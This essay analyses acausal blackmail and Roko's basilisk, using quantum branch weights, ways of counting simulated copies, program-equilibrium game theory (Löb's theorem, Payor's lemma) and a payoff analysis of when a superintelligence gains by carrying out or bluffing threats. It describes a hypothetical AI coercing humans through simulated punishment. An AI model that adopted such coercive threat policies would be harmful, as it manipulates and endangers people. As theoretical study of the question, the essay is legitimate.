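Even if sisyphus is right that under many-worlds the scenario certainly happens in some branch, that alone is not a reason to act on it. By the same reasoning, all the air in a room rushes into one corner in some branch, and people who accept many-worlds take no precautions against that.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, branches differ in weight, which for each branch is the square of its amplitude. If an experiment gives one result with weight 0.9 and another with weight 0.1, laboratories that repeat it see the first result about nine times in ten. Someone who believes in a single world calls 0.1 the probability of the second result, while someone who believes in many worlds thinks both results happen and 0.1 is the second one's share. Both should pay the same for a ticket that wins on the second result. Similarly, a very unlikely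 result becomes certain under many worlds but has very little weight, so a ticket that wins on it is worth the same under either view.

Counting branches equally would give a different answer, but branches have no definite number. Decoherence separates them gradually, without sharp boundaries, so the count depends on how finely one divides them. Their total weight doesn't, because splitting a branch divides its weight between the pieces.

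Accounts differ on what the weights mean. On one, they measure a person's uncertainty about which branch they will find themselves in. On another, a person who knows the physics has nothing to be uncertain about, and the weights measure how much it is reasonable to care about each branch. Both accounts discount the alien by the same amount, so a frightened reader can accept either.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

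Soares showed how severe this discount can become for schemes like Matolcsi's. Suppose that the lucky branches, whose survivors would do the paying, are 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away. Their weight is then smaller by a factor of

2^75 ≈ 3.8 × 10^22.

Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figures that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what is reachable now. That implies roughly 15 billion reachable galaxies and, at 100 billion stars each, about 1.5 × 10^21 stars. If the survivors offered every one, an AI that values matter in proportion to its amount would value the offer at 0.04 of a star. Soares chose 75 because it is about the point at which offering a whole universe is worth less than one star, not as an estimate of how unlucky humanity is.

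The thread did not settle how far away the lucky branches are. Soares pointed out that giving humanity a 20% chance is different from thinking that 20% of branches succeed, since a person may be unsure which way a nearly fixed outcome will go. Matolcsi thought 2^−75 was far too small even for branches that split off within the last few years, because wars, illnesses and political accidents all change the result a little. Another commenter argued that if Soares's work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, and one quantum event around his conception decided whether he would exist, then a single coin toss can change the odds by far more than 2^−75. Soares agreed that 75 tosses starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough. He still guessed that it would take more than 75 if the tosses started today, but he was not confident.

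For hostile aliens there is no comparable argument to have, because nobody knows the first thing about how common they are. Still, the arithmetic shows what carries over from payments to threats. A harm in a branch with 2^−75 of the target's weight shrinks by the same factor as a payment would. The difference is that the survivors could pay only with matter, at a rate of one star for one star, and so they ran out. A threatener pays in computing, and can make up for a small weight by running more copies. The planet-sized computer runs 10^26 minds at once. If every copy counts equally within its branch, w is 2^−75 and

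w × N = 10^26 / (3.8 × 10^22) ≈ 2,600.

On these assumptions, a computer devoted to one person can run enough copies of them to outweigh the discount, so that person is almost certainly a copy. Sisyphus was right that numbers can make up for rarity, at least rarity of this size.

Every ten further coincidences multiply the number of copies needed to compensate by a thousand. The table gives the number of copies needed to bring w × N up to 1, and the time the planet-sized computer would need to simulate 80 years for each of them.

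| Even-odds coincidences | Copies needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 11 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1 million years |
| 150 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 10^21 years |

Beyond about 314 coincidences, the simulations would take more than the 10^120 operations that the observable universe could have performed. Simulating an hour of each life instead of 80 years cuts the computation by a factor of 700,000, but this allows only 19 more coincidences.

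### Copying people at random

These calculations assume that the alien targets one known person. The alien in another branch can only pick a target at random, so someone whose existence depended on k chance events has about a 1 in 2^k chance of being picked.

Adding this to the discount would count the same rarity twice. The person's own branch is one of the 2^k that those events could have produced, so the real person's share of the branches is exactly the alien's chance of producing them. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made the same point about resurrection. Someone who tries to bring back a dead person by generating random data will almost certainly produce a stranger. But if people in all the other branches do the same, each stranger is a lost friend of someone in another branch, and everyone comes back somewhere. The important quantity is therefore the share of branches in which anyone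 makes the attempt.

For threats, the k events behind one person's life therefore cancel. What remains is the weight of all the branches with such an alien compared with the weight of all those with people like the target. Suppose that this ratio is 2^−75. An alien that spreads its 10^26 copies evenly over a world of 8 billion people has about 10^16 for each of them, so w × N falls from 2,600 to

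2,600 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^−7,

or about one chance in 3 million of being a copy. If the alien copies only the people who have thought about acausal blackmail, the number rises again, because it divides the copies among fewer people. All of this rests on a made-up 75. With 40 coincidences in its place the same computer would swamp the real population, and with 150 it would be negligible.

### Does a thousandth copy add anything?

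The sums also depend on counting every copy in a branch as much as a flesh-and-blood person there. Turchin and colleagues describe a puzzle that makes this hard to accept. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, creatures called Ebborians have flat minds that can be split into two thinner ones, each thinking exactly as the original did. Similarly, a computer's wires carry more charge than they need, so an engineer could in principle split it into two thinner computers that each run the same program on half the energy. If copies count equally, the split doubles the number of simulated people, although the same electrons are doing the same things.

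Turchin and colleagues conclude that a mind's weight should be proportional to the energy of its computation, because slicing the machine doesn't change that energy. The argument is a problem for simply counting copies, but it gives less support to their own rule, since slicing leaves other quantities unchanged too. Under their rule, a copy that takes less energy to run counts for less, so the alien can't get the same weight from less energy by making its computer more efficient. It could add weight by deliberately wasting energy, a possibility they mention for an AI that wants control over most observers, but it would have to supply the extra energy.

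Under this rule, a copy that runs at Landauer's limit and erases one bit per operation counts for about 1/700,000 of a living brain. If it erases 100,000 bits per operation, it counts for about a seventh. A planet-sized computer devoted to one person could offset 75 coincidences at the second weight but not at the first.

A third rule comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated a thing is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit in the program that picks out an observer halves that observer's weight. The program has to specify the laws of physics, then the branch, then the observer's place in it. Specifying the branch takes one bit for each coin toss along the way, so 75 coincidences still reduce the weight by a factor of 2^75.

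The change comes with the copies. Suppose that a bits are enough to point to the alien's computer. Saying which of its N copies is meant takes another log₂ N bits, about 86 for 10^26 copies. The weight of one copy is then

2^−(a + log₂ N) = 2^−a / N,

and all N copies together weigh N × 2^−a / N = 2^−a. The N has dropped out. A computer with 10^26 copies carries no more weight than a computer with one, and the alien can't make up for the rarity of its branch by running more.

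That result depends on how the program finds a copy. If it uses coordinates in the universe without referring to the computer, the address stays the same length however many copies there are, so each new copy adds its full weight. The total weight includes both kinds of address. Extra copies add little when the computer is easy to describe and the universe is large, and more when the copies are scattered with nothing to distinguish their locations.

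The rules produce very different results for the same case, a planet-sized computer running 10^26 copies of one person in a branch 75 coincidences away. The last row assumes the original and the alien's computer are otherwise equally easy to locate.

| How copies count | w × N | Chance of being a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2,600 | 99.96% |
| By energy, 100,000 bits erased per operation | 380 | 99.7% |
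| By energy, one bit erased per operation | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| By description length, computer located first | 3 × 10^−23 | about 3 in 10^23 |

Turchin and colleagues also use program length, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the last row. They argue that many worlds could produce any given observation, that the worlds that take the simplest or least computation should dominate, and that illusions are simpler than the real thing. For example, most people see nuclear explosions only in films. On this view, the most common simulations would use little computation and be built around a single person. But the films exist because a large and complicated world contains cameras and studios, and a program that produces a simulated person inside an alien's computer has to produce the alien's universe first. The simplest program also isn't necessarily the one that takes the least computation,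 since a short program can take an enormous time to run and a simulation that takes little computation may need a long program.

No experiment can show which of these rules is right, because a copy and its original would report the same results. Each rule is also hard to apply in an infinite universe, where there may be infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, and their ratio depends on the order in which one counts them. An alien trying to work out how many copies would frighten someone would therefore need to know which rule that person used, and most people have never chosen one.

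## Predicting an agent that is predicting you

An alien that wants to frighten someone needs to know how that person counts copies. The alien and the person also have to predict each other, and each prediction contains the other, so it isn't obvious that either can finish predicting.

### The regress

Suppose that A predicts B by simulating B in full, and B predicts A in the same way. A's simulation soon reaches the point where B starts simulating A. To continue, A has to run a simulated A, which starts simulating B, and so on without end. A faster computer wouldn't help. If A's run takes at least one step more than the run of B inside it, and B's run takes at least one step more than the run of A inside it, then the running times satisfy

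T_A ≥ T_B + 1 ≥ T_A + 2,

which is impossible for any finite time.

The regress arises only if each side simulates the other. A threatener that simulates a person with no interest in aliens gets an answer as soon as the simulated person decides, but such a person is no use to an acausal blackmailer.

Either side could stop the simulation at some depth and use a guess in place of further simulation, but that guess can determine the prediction at every level above it. Suppose the target complies only if it predicts that the threatener punishes refusals, and the threatener adopts that policy only if it predicts that the target will comply. If the guess is that the target complies, the threatener adopts the policy and the target complies at every level. If the guess is that the target refuses, the threatener doesn't adopt the policy and the target refuses at every level. Both outcomes are consistent,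 and simulating to a greater depth doesn't help to choose between them.

### What no general procedure can decide

A target might hope to avoid simulation by examining the threatener's program and working out what it would do. The halting problem limits this approach. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

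Suppose that a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops on any given input. Someone could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs forever if that program would stop when given its own text, and stops otherwise. When given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as carrying out threats. For any program M, we can build a threatener that responds to a refusal by running M to the end and then punishing. This threatener punishes if and only if M stops. A procedure that could tell which threateners punish would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

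Some agents can still be easy to predict, such as a program whose only instruction is "never punish". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, of limited length, that its opponent will defect. If the opponent always defects, a limit of ten characters is too short for any proof, but a billion characters (about 200,000 pages) is plenty. A threatener could make itself equally simple so that people would believe its threats, but it would still have to get its program to the target, which an alien beyond the horizon or in another branch can't do.

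Real agents also have deadlines. Anyone can find out whether a program punishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps, so the halting theorem doesn't apply. Prediction can still require too much computation, because some programs can't be predicted much faster than by running them. This favours the threatener, since a planet-sized computer can run a human mind using very little of its capacity, while a human can't run a superintelligence.

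### Two predictors can't both be infallible

A physical device might use unknown physics to compute what no ordinary computer can, so the limits on programs may not apply to it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) proves limits that hold for any device, whatever the laws of physics. The simplest is that no device can answer every question about the world correctly. If someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer is wrong.

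Wolpert's result for two devices bears more directly on blackmail. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) describes a device by two functions of u, the complete history of the universe. X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it is asked, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices can't each infer the other's answers.

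The proof takes only a few lines. Call the devices Alice and Bob.

- If Alice can infer Bob's answer, some setup makes her answer correctly whether Bob's answer is no. With that setup, Y_A = −Y_B.
- If Bob can infer Alice's answer, some setup makes him answer correctly whether Alice's answer is yes. With that setup, Y_B = Y_A.
- Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history. Then Y_A = −Y_A, which is impossible for +1 or −1.

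The proof does not depend on how the devices work. The contradiction would remain even if they could send signals faster than light or solve the halting problem.

The theorem applies only to predictions that are guaranteed to be correct, and a blackmailer doesn't need that guarantee. Wolpert has another result about the error probabilities of two devices, similar in form to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but nobody has used it to show that mutual prediction is too unreliable for threats. The theorem also assumes that the devices are independent. Two copies of one program that always receive the same input aren't independent, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they predict each other. It allows one device to infer all the others as long as none of them can infer it, so a superintelligence could predict every human if no human could predict it.

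Wolpert's theorem rules out the version of the threat in which the alien and the target are independent and each knows for certain what the other will do. A threat between less reliable predictors is still possible.

### Ending the regress with a coin

One branch of game theory studies mutual prediction by having players submit programs that play for them and can read each other's source code. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained it in an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Each player gets more by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both end up with $1 when they could have had $3. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

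The oldest solution, from the 1980s, is a program that gives the $3 if the other program has exactly the same text, and otherwise takes the $1. If both players submit it, both get $3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most $1. But if one copy has even a single extra space, the texts differ and both programs take the $1. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but a human and an alien who have never been in contact would have no reason to write the same one.

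A more flexible program would run the other program and copy what it does. That works if one player publishes a program first and the other responds to it. If both submit copying programs at once, each runs the other forever.

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a small change that ends the loop. With a small probability ε, the program gives the $3 without looking at its opponent, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. Let E be the expected number of simulations. There is a first simulation with probability 1 − ε, and after it the situation is the same as at the start, so

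E = (1 − ε)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε at 1%, the programs run 99 simulations on average before one of them gives without simulating the other. Every level above copies that choice, and both players get $3. Filan thought this wasteful, because almost all the computation is the two programs repeatedly simulating each other. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a sophisticated compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the intermediate steps.

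A selfish opponent has good reason to go along with this. If it gives with probability c, the program gives to it with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the opponent expects

3 × (ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) dollars.

If ε is below 2/3, this sum rises with c, so always giving is best. With ε at 1%, an opponent that always takes gets $1.03 on average.

The method becomes harder to use with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if a program simulates two others, each with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This average is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. An alien that had to account for other aliens' threats would face this problem.

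Oesterheld's program also gives $3 to an opponent that would have given anyway, even a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Filan would prefer a program that first checks whether the opponent's choice depends on the program's own. He notes that this means checking two things at every level, so the simulations branch into a tree. A blackmailer needs the same check to find out whether its threat would change what the target does.

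The coin doesn't remove the importance of the guess at the bottom. Suppose two copying programs use the same ε, but one gives when it acts without looking and the other takes. The first then gives with probability

p = ε + (1 − ε)² × p, which gives p = 1/(2 − ε),

or slightly more than one half. What the players do is now almost a coin toss, although both programs copy faithfully. A threatener and a target with different default assumptions would be in the same position, even if they could read each other's programs.

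### Replacing simulation with proof

A program can also avoid the loop by searching for a proof about its opponent. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each is trying to prove what the other will do, which seems to create the same loop. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

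Löb's theorem concerns formal systems, in which every proof follows fixed rules from fixed axioms. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. This is surprising because a consistent system can't prove that conditional for every statement. Now let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

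A program that searches through all possible proofs may never stop if there is no proof to find. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length. The two limits don't have to be equal, as long as both are large enough. Such a program cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it if its proof system is sound.

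*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that programs based on proofs can cooperate with programs based on simulation. The simplest case is a program that searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Such a proof is easy to find against the program with the coin, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. So the two programmers don't need to agree on a method, although each program still needs the other's text.

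### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter way to reach the same kind of cooperation. In his lemma, ⊢ means that the system proves whatever follows it, □x is the statement in the system's own language that x is provable, and → means "if … then".

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. The lemma is:

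If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In words, suppose it is provable that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy. Then it is provable that the group cooperates. The proof needs two rules. Necessitation allows a step from ⊢ A to ⊢ □A, so whatever the system proves, it can also prove to be provable. Distributivity allows a step from □(A → B) to □A → □B. The six lines are:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true of any statement x, because a true statement follows from anything.
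2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by the two rules.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. The group is trustworthy. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). The group is verifiably trustworthy. This follows from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x. The group cooperates. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

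The agents in the proof don't have to simulate each other, and the proof doesn't involve a chain of predictions about predictions. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a proof of group cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines, three times as many as this proof.

The lemma may also suit agents that are unsure about each other. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in some theories where a system assigns probabilities to statements about itself, while Payor's proof uses only the two basic rules. A probabilistic version would be important here because a person thinking about an alien has guesses rather than proofs. *Payor’s Lemma*, a reference page on the result, describes such a version only as a possibility.

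### Are proofs cheaper than simulations?

Critch uses these results in an account of norms that many civilisations might share. He also argues that agents would reason about each other with proofs because nested simulations take far more computation. Oesterheld had argued in 2019 that simulating an opponent takes less computation than proving things about it. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can save computation by first trying the hypotheses most likely to end the loop. The length of the proof then doesn't depend on any ε, whereas Oesterheld's program needs more simulations as its ε gets smaller.

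The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that searching for proofs is intractable. Even a short proof can be very hard to find. For simplicity, Critch and colleagues assume a program that checks every string of characters in alphabetical order to see whether it is a proof. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 100^61 = 10^122 strings of 61 characters, more than the 10^120 operations that the observable universe could have performed. Real proof software uses much better search methods, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too. But that software works on programs that people wrote to be understood, and nobody can prove much about what a human brain or a large neural network will do.

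Kosoy also objects that nobody knows a natural way to extend these arguments far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. She still expects some other kind of mathematics to justify cooperation between similar reasoners. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but similarly questions which programs anyone could really prove things about. Filan regards the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs and hopes that something like Löb's theorem also holds for such beliefs.

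Critch is right that a proof can avoid the regress, but as Kosoy points out, that doesn't make the proof easy to find. Kosoy's point matters more for acausal blackmail. The proof of Payor's lemma takes only six lines because it starts from an assumption about the whole group, and showing that this assumption holds for real agents would take most of the work. A person has no description of the alien's mind that could be used to show this.

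### Whether logic favours cooperation

Although the examples so far have all ended well, the proofs don't show that mutual prediction leads to cooperation rather than coercion. In Payor's lemma, x can be any statement, including "the target pays and the threatener leaves it alone", and all six lines would still be valid. But the lemma's assumption is less likely to hold for blackmail. Traders want to be the kind of agents that do their part once they have verified that the others will, whereas a blackmail target doesn't want this unless it already expects something worse.

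Oesterheld makes a similar point about programs based on Löb's theorem. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so if a program does A whenever it can prove that its opponent does A, two copies will both do A, whatever A is. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it will defect against each other, provided they can search long enough. Two copies of a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation will cooperate, even though that program sounds less generous.

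Some program equilibria also openly depend on punishment. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved that programs that compare each other's text can sustain any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on that player. In the $1 and $3 game, suppose A gives 60% of the time and B always gives. A expects $3.40 and B only $1.80. B accepts this because A's program takes the dollar every time if B submits any other program, which would leave B with at most $1. B would still do better by accepting if A gave only slightly more than a third of the time.

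Blackmail fits the same theorem. Suppose a threatener demands $5, and can do $10 of harm to the target at a cost of $1 to itself. Both players submit a program with the following rules:

- If the other program has the same text, the target pays and the threatener does no harm.
- If the other program has a different text, the target refuses and the threatener does the harm.

The target loses $5 and would lose at least $10 by changing its program. The threatener gains $5 and would gain nothing by changing its own, since the target would then refuse. This is an equilibrium, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat.

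A target that always refuses and a threatener that never punishes are also in equilibrium. The threatener can't gain by switching to a program that punishes, because the target would refuse anyway and punishing would cost $1. Since both outcomes are equilibria, the theory neither rules out threats nor gives a reason to expect them. It also applies only if a program does exactly what its text requires, even when punishing has become pointless. Real threateners may not be built that way, and a distant target can't check whether they are.

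### When the weaker reasoner does better

When there are several equilibria, it can matter who settles on a policy first, and the stronger reasoner doesn't always have the advantage. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects posts, beginning with one by the user cousin_it, about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player is much more powerful than the predictor. The player can simulate the predictor completely, while the predictor can't simulate the player in detail but understands in general how the player makes decisions.

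Before choosing, the player simulates the predictor and learns what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so the player takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows the player will look and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the player gets $1,000. A less capable player who couldn't run the simulation, and whom the predictor expected to take only the closed box, would get $1,000,000.

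The problem seems fair to clever players. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a common test of fairness, under which a player's reward should depend on what the player does and not on which decision theory the player uses. The problem seems to pass, because the predictor cares only whether the player takes one box or two. The player's mistake was to leave the choice open until after the simulation. A player who decided beforehand to take one box, and did so whatever the simulation showed, would get the million.

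In acausal blackmail, only the superintelligence can simulate the other side in detail. If a person has already committed to refusing, a perfect simulation of that person will show the refusal, and the superintelligence learns only that a threat would be wasted. If the superintelligence commits to punishing first, and the target can see this, the target has to respond to a fixed policy. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first, which can lead to a race. But a person who can't simulate the superintelligence never finds out what it has committed to, so it gains nothing from that person by committing first.

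## Telling a real threat from a pretended one

A person can't find out whether a superintelligence has committed to punishing refusals, so the superintelligence can let the person believe in the punishment and then not carry it out. It can bluff this way without sending a message or doing anything else.

### Punishing a choice that is already made

A threatener that follows causal decision theory gains nothing by punishing a refusal that has already happened. According to LessWrong, commenters on Roko's post objected that the AI he described would have no real reason to follow through on its threat.

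Ordinary blackmailers sometimes carry out a threat that can no longer earn them money, because the next victim will hear about it. A causal AI could punish for the same reason if later targets were watching. But people who decided before the AI existed couldn't have watched it, and people in other quantum branches can't watch it either.

A causal AI might also change how it reasons. If others can predict it, it may do better as an agent that keeps its promises and threats, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as one. A LessWrong user called Tailcalled argued that this reason covers only deals that begin after the rewriting, because a causal AI sees no benefit in influencing its own past. Horosphere (2026), a pseudonymous user who thinks that none of the usual objections to the basilisk is conclusive, disputes this in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which LessWrong's readers voted down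 to a score of −8. Horosphere argues that an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can would also gain from threatening people in its past. But only an AI that already uses a logical decision theory would count that as a gain. Tailcalled's argument therefore holds for AIs that start out causal, but it does not cover an AI whose makers or training gave it a logical decision theory from the beginning.

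An AI of that kind chooses a policy without treating the target's refusal as fixed. If targets predict it accurately, a policy of punishing refusal may bring in enough compliance to be worthwhile, even though each punishment is a waste. Similarly, a player who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem leaves a visible $1,000 behind. The objection that punishment comes too late is therefore decisive against a causal threatener but not against a logical one.

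### Yudkowsky's explanation of 2014

Yudkowsky conceded this point in a 2014 explanation that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. He wrote that most challenges to the standard view that rational players always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also challenge the simplest reason why the basilisk would fail. He then argued that the basilisk fails for another reason, which the prisoner's dilemma also illustrates.

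A selfish player in that game does best by defecting while the other player cooperates in the belief that both will. The other player can rule this out only by knowing a great deal about how the selfish player decides. In blackmail, the threatener defects by letting the target believe in the punishment without using any resources on it. If the target can't detect this, the threatener has no reason to use resources on the punishment.

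Yudkowsky's theory requires such knowledge even when both players are trying to cooperate. He concluded that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to become a target for blackmail, even on purpose. He allowed that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might manage it, but saw no reason for a person to try, since success would only give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

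He also wrote that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case this one turned out to have a flaw. Nobody else can assess them until he publishes them, so they add nothing to the case. Readers can check the published argument by working out what a threatener would gain from intending to carry out its threat.

### When it pays to mean it

The threatener's results depend on its policy and on what the target does. G is again what the threatener gains if the target complies, and C is what the threatener loses by punishing.

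| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | G | −C |
| Pretended threat | G | 0 |

If the target complies, a real threat and a pretended one have the same result, because nobody gets punished. If the target refuses, pretending is better for the threatener. A real threat can therefore be the better policy only if it makes the target more likely to comply.

Let p be the chance that the target complies with a real threat, and let d be the amount by which this exceeds the chance of complying with a pretended one. A real threat is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average, and a pretended one is worth (p − d)G. The real one is better if

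d × G > (1 − p) × C.

The condition in the first section compared threatening with doing nothing to influence the target, so it included all the compliance that fear produces. The condition here includes only the compliance that the threatener would lose by bluffing.

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people makes compliance slightly more likely, and that even a slight increase is worth the resources. The commenter is partly right. A threatener might gain control of many galaxies by using a little computing, so G could be enormously larger than C. Suppose that G/C is 10^20 and that hardly anyone complies, so p is close to zero. By the formula, a real threat is then worthwhile if d is greater than 10^−20. If d is 10^−24, the expected gain is a ten-thousandth of C, and the threatener does better by bluffing. If d is 10^−18,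 the expected gain is a hundred times C, and the threat is worth carrying out. Making C ten times larger would change neither result. Yudkowsky's explanation mentions the waste of resources, but when G is this much larger than C, it has to depend almost entirely on d.

Fear and d are easy to confuse. Suppose that a target concludes that the threat is real with probability t if it is real and with probability f if it is pretended, and that reaching this conclusion raises the chance of complying by x. Then

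d = (t − f) × x.

A terrified reader might be 90% sure that the threat is real and might be very likely to give in. But if the reader would be just as sure about a bluff, then t and f are both 0.9 and d is zero. The threatener would gain nothing by punishing anyone, because it already has all the compliance it can get from this reader's fear.

The value of d could even be negative. Someone who found out that an AI really would punish people might try much harder to stop anyone from building it, as Roko's own sympathy for the mob with pitchforks suggests. A threatener that meant its threat would then get less compliance, and would also have to spend resources on the punishment.

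LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob avoids the difficulty by letting Alice read Bob's source code. She can tell from the code whether he is bluffing, so t is close to 1 and f is close to 0. But nobody has read the code of a machine that doesn't exist yet, or of one that belongs to an alien in another branch.

### What it is worth paying to find out

Game theorists have studied what happens when one player can pay to look at the other's program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) begins with an example in which Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines, and neither makes anything.

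Bobble then shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000. Bobble cheats at this rate because, if Alice would otherwise trust the AI, a simulation saves her $100,000 whenever it catches a cheat. At 7%, a simulation is therefore worth on average exactly the $7,000 she pays. If the programmer charged $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate five times in six. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without simulating, also remains.

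Kovařík and colleagues prove that nobody uses simulation whenever its price exceeds the difference between the best result the simulating player could ever get and the result that player can guarantee without simulating. For Alice, that difference is $25,000. Her payoffs put the actual limit lower, because the information is worth at most $20,000 to her however often Bobble cheats. Above $20,000, the game is the same as if Bobble had never shared the code.

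The same calculation works for a blackmail target who could pay to find out whether a threat is real. Take the earlier example, in which the threatener demands $5 and can do $10 of harm at a cost of $1 to itself. Let r be the chance that the threat is real, and c the price of checking. The target's expected losses are:

- $5 for paying without checking
- $10 × r for refusing without checking
- $5 × r + c for checking, and then paying only if the threat is real

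Checking is the best of these only if c is less than both 5r and 5(1 − r), so it is never worth more than $2.50. Kovařík and colleagues give a general limit of $5, the size of the demand. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the threatened harm, because a target who could avoid the harm by paying $5 would never spend more than that to find out whether to pay. For a person facing a superintelligence, checking means simulating it, which Raemon compared to having a brain the size of a planet. No demand that a human could meet would justify that expense.

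A target that lacks the resources to check whether a threat is real behaves the same way either way, so d is zero and the threatener never does better by meaning it. In the natural outcome, the threatener bluffs and the target refuses. In another equilibrium, the target always gives in and the threatener is prepared to punish refusal at least half the time, which takes no resources as long as nobody refuses. This equilibrium is fragile because if even one target in a thousand refuses, the threatener saves resources by bluffing, and once it always bluffs, targets have no reason to give in.

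Being able to check can make the target worse off. If checking costs $1, there is an equilibrium in which the threat is real 20% of the time, and the target refuses without checking five times in six and checks the rest of the time. The target loses $2 on average, and the threatener breaks even. If the target couldn't check, the threatener could bluff, the target could refuse, and neither would lose anything. Kovařík and colleagues give a similar example, in which the first player has a move that is better for them whatever the second player does. Without simulation, the first player uses that move and the second gets 2. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the first player gives up the better move, because the second will see this and adapt, and the second gets 1. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone would have a reason to work at understanding a blackmailer well enough to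 be blackmailed.

In their model, Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has simulated the other always chooses the best reply for itself, and so never carries out a threat that has become pointless. They describe this as a restriction on their results. If the threatener simulates the target and sees it refuse, the threatener's best reply is to leave the target alone. Blackmail then fails by assumption, so the model can't be used to prove that it fails. In the calculation for the $5 demand, the target simulates the threatener, whose policy is treated as already settled. The calculation leaves out a target who sees that the threat is real and refuses anyway.

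Two of the practical problems they list are also much worse for acausal blackmail. The simulated agent has to be the one the simulator will face, and it must not be able to tell the simulation from reality. Alice can at least ask Bobble for the code. A person who imagines an AI that punishes refusals has made up the AI's behavior, and the real AI could easily tell whether a human was imagining it or it was acting in the world.

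### How good a model is good enough

Raemon's requirement of a planet-sized brain may be too strict, because people often predict things they can't simulate. People can't reliably predict a top chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will seldom give up its queen for a pawn. If short proofs can replace simulations in acausal trade, as Critch argues, a short argument might also be enough for blackmail.

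Horosphere argues, against Yudkowsky, that a target can ignore most of a superintelligence's mind because most of it has no bearing on whether the superintelligence punishes anyone. On this view, the argument for the basilisk is simple enough for a human to follow and contains everything the AI's decision depends on. The human and the AI would then be doing the same reasoning, much as two copies of a program do.

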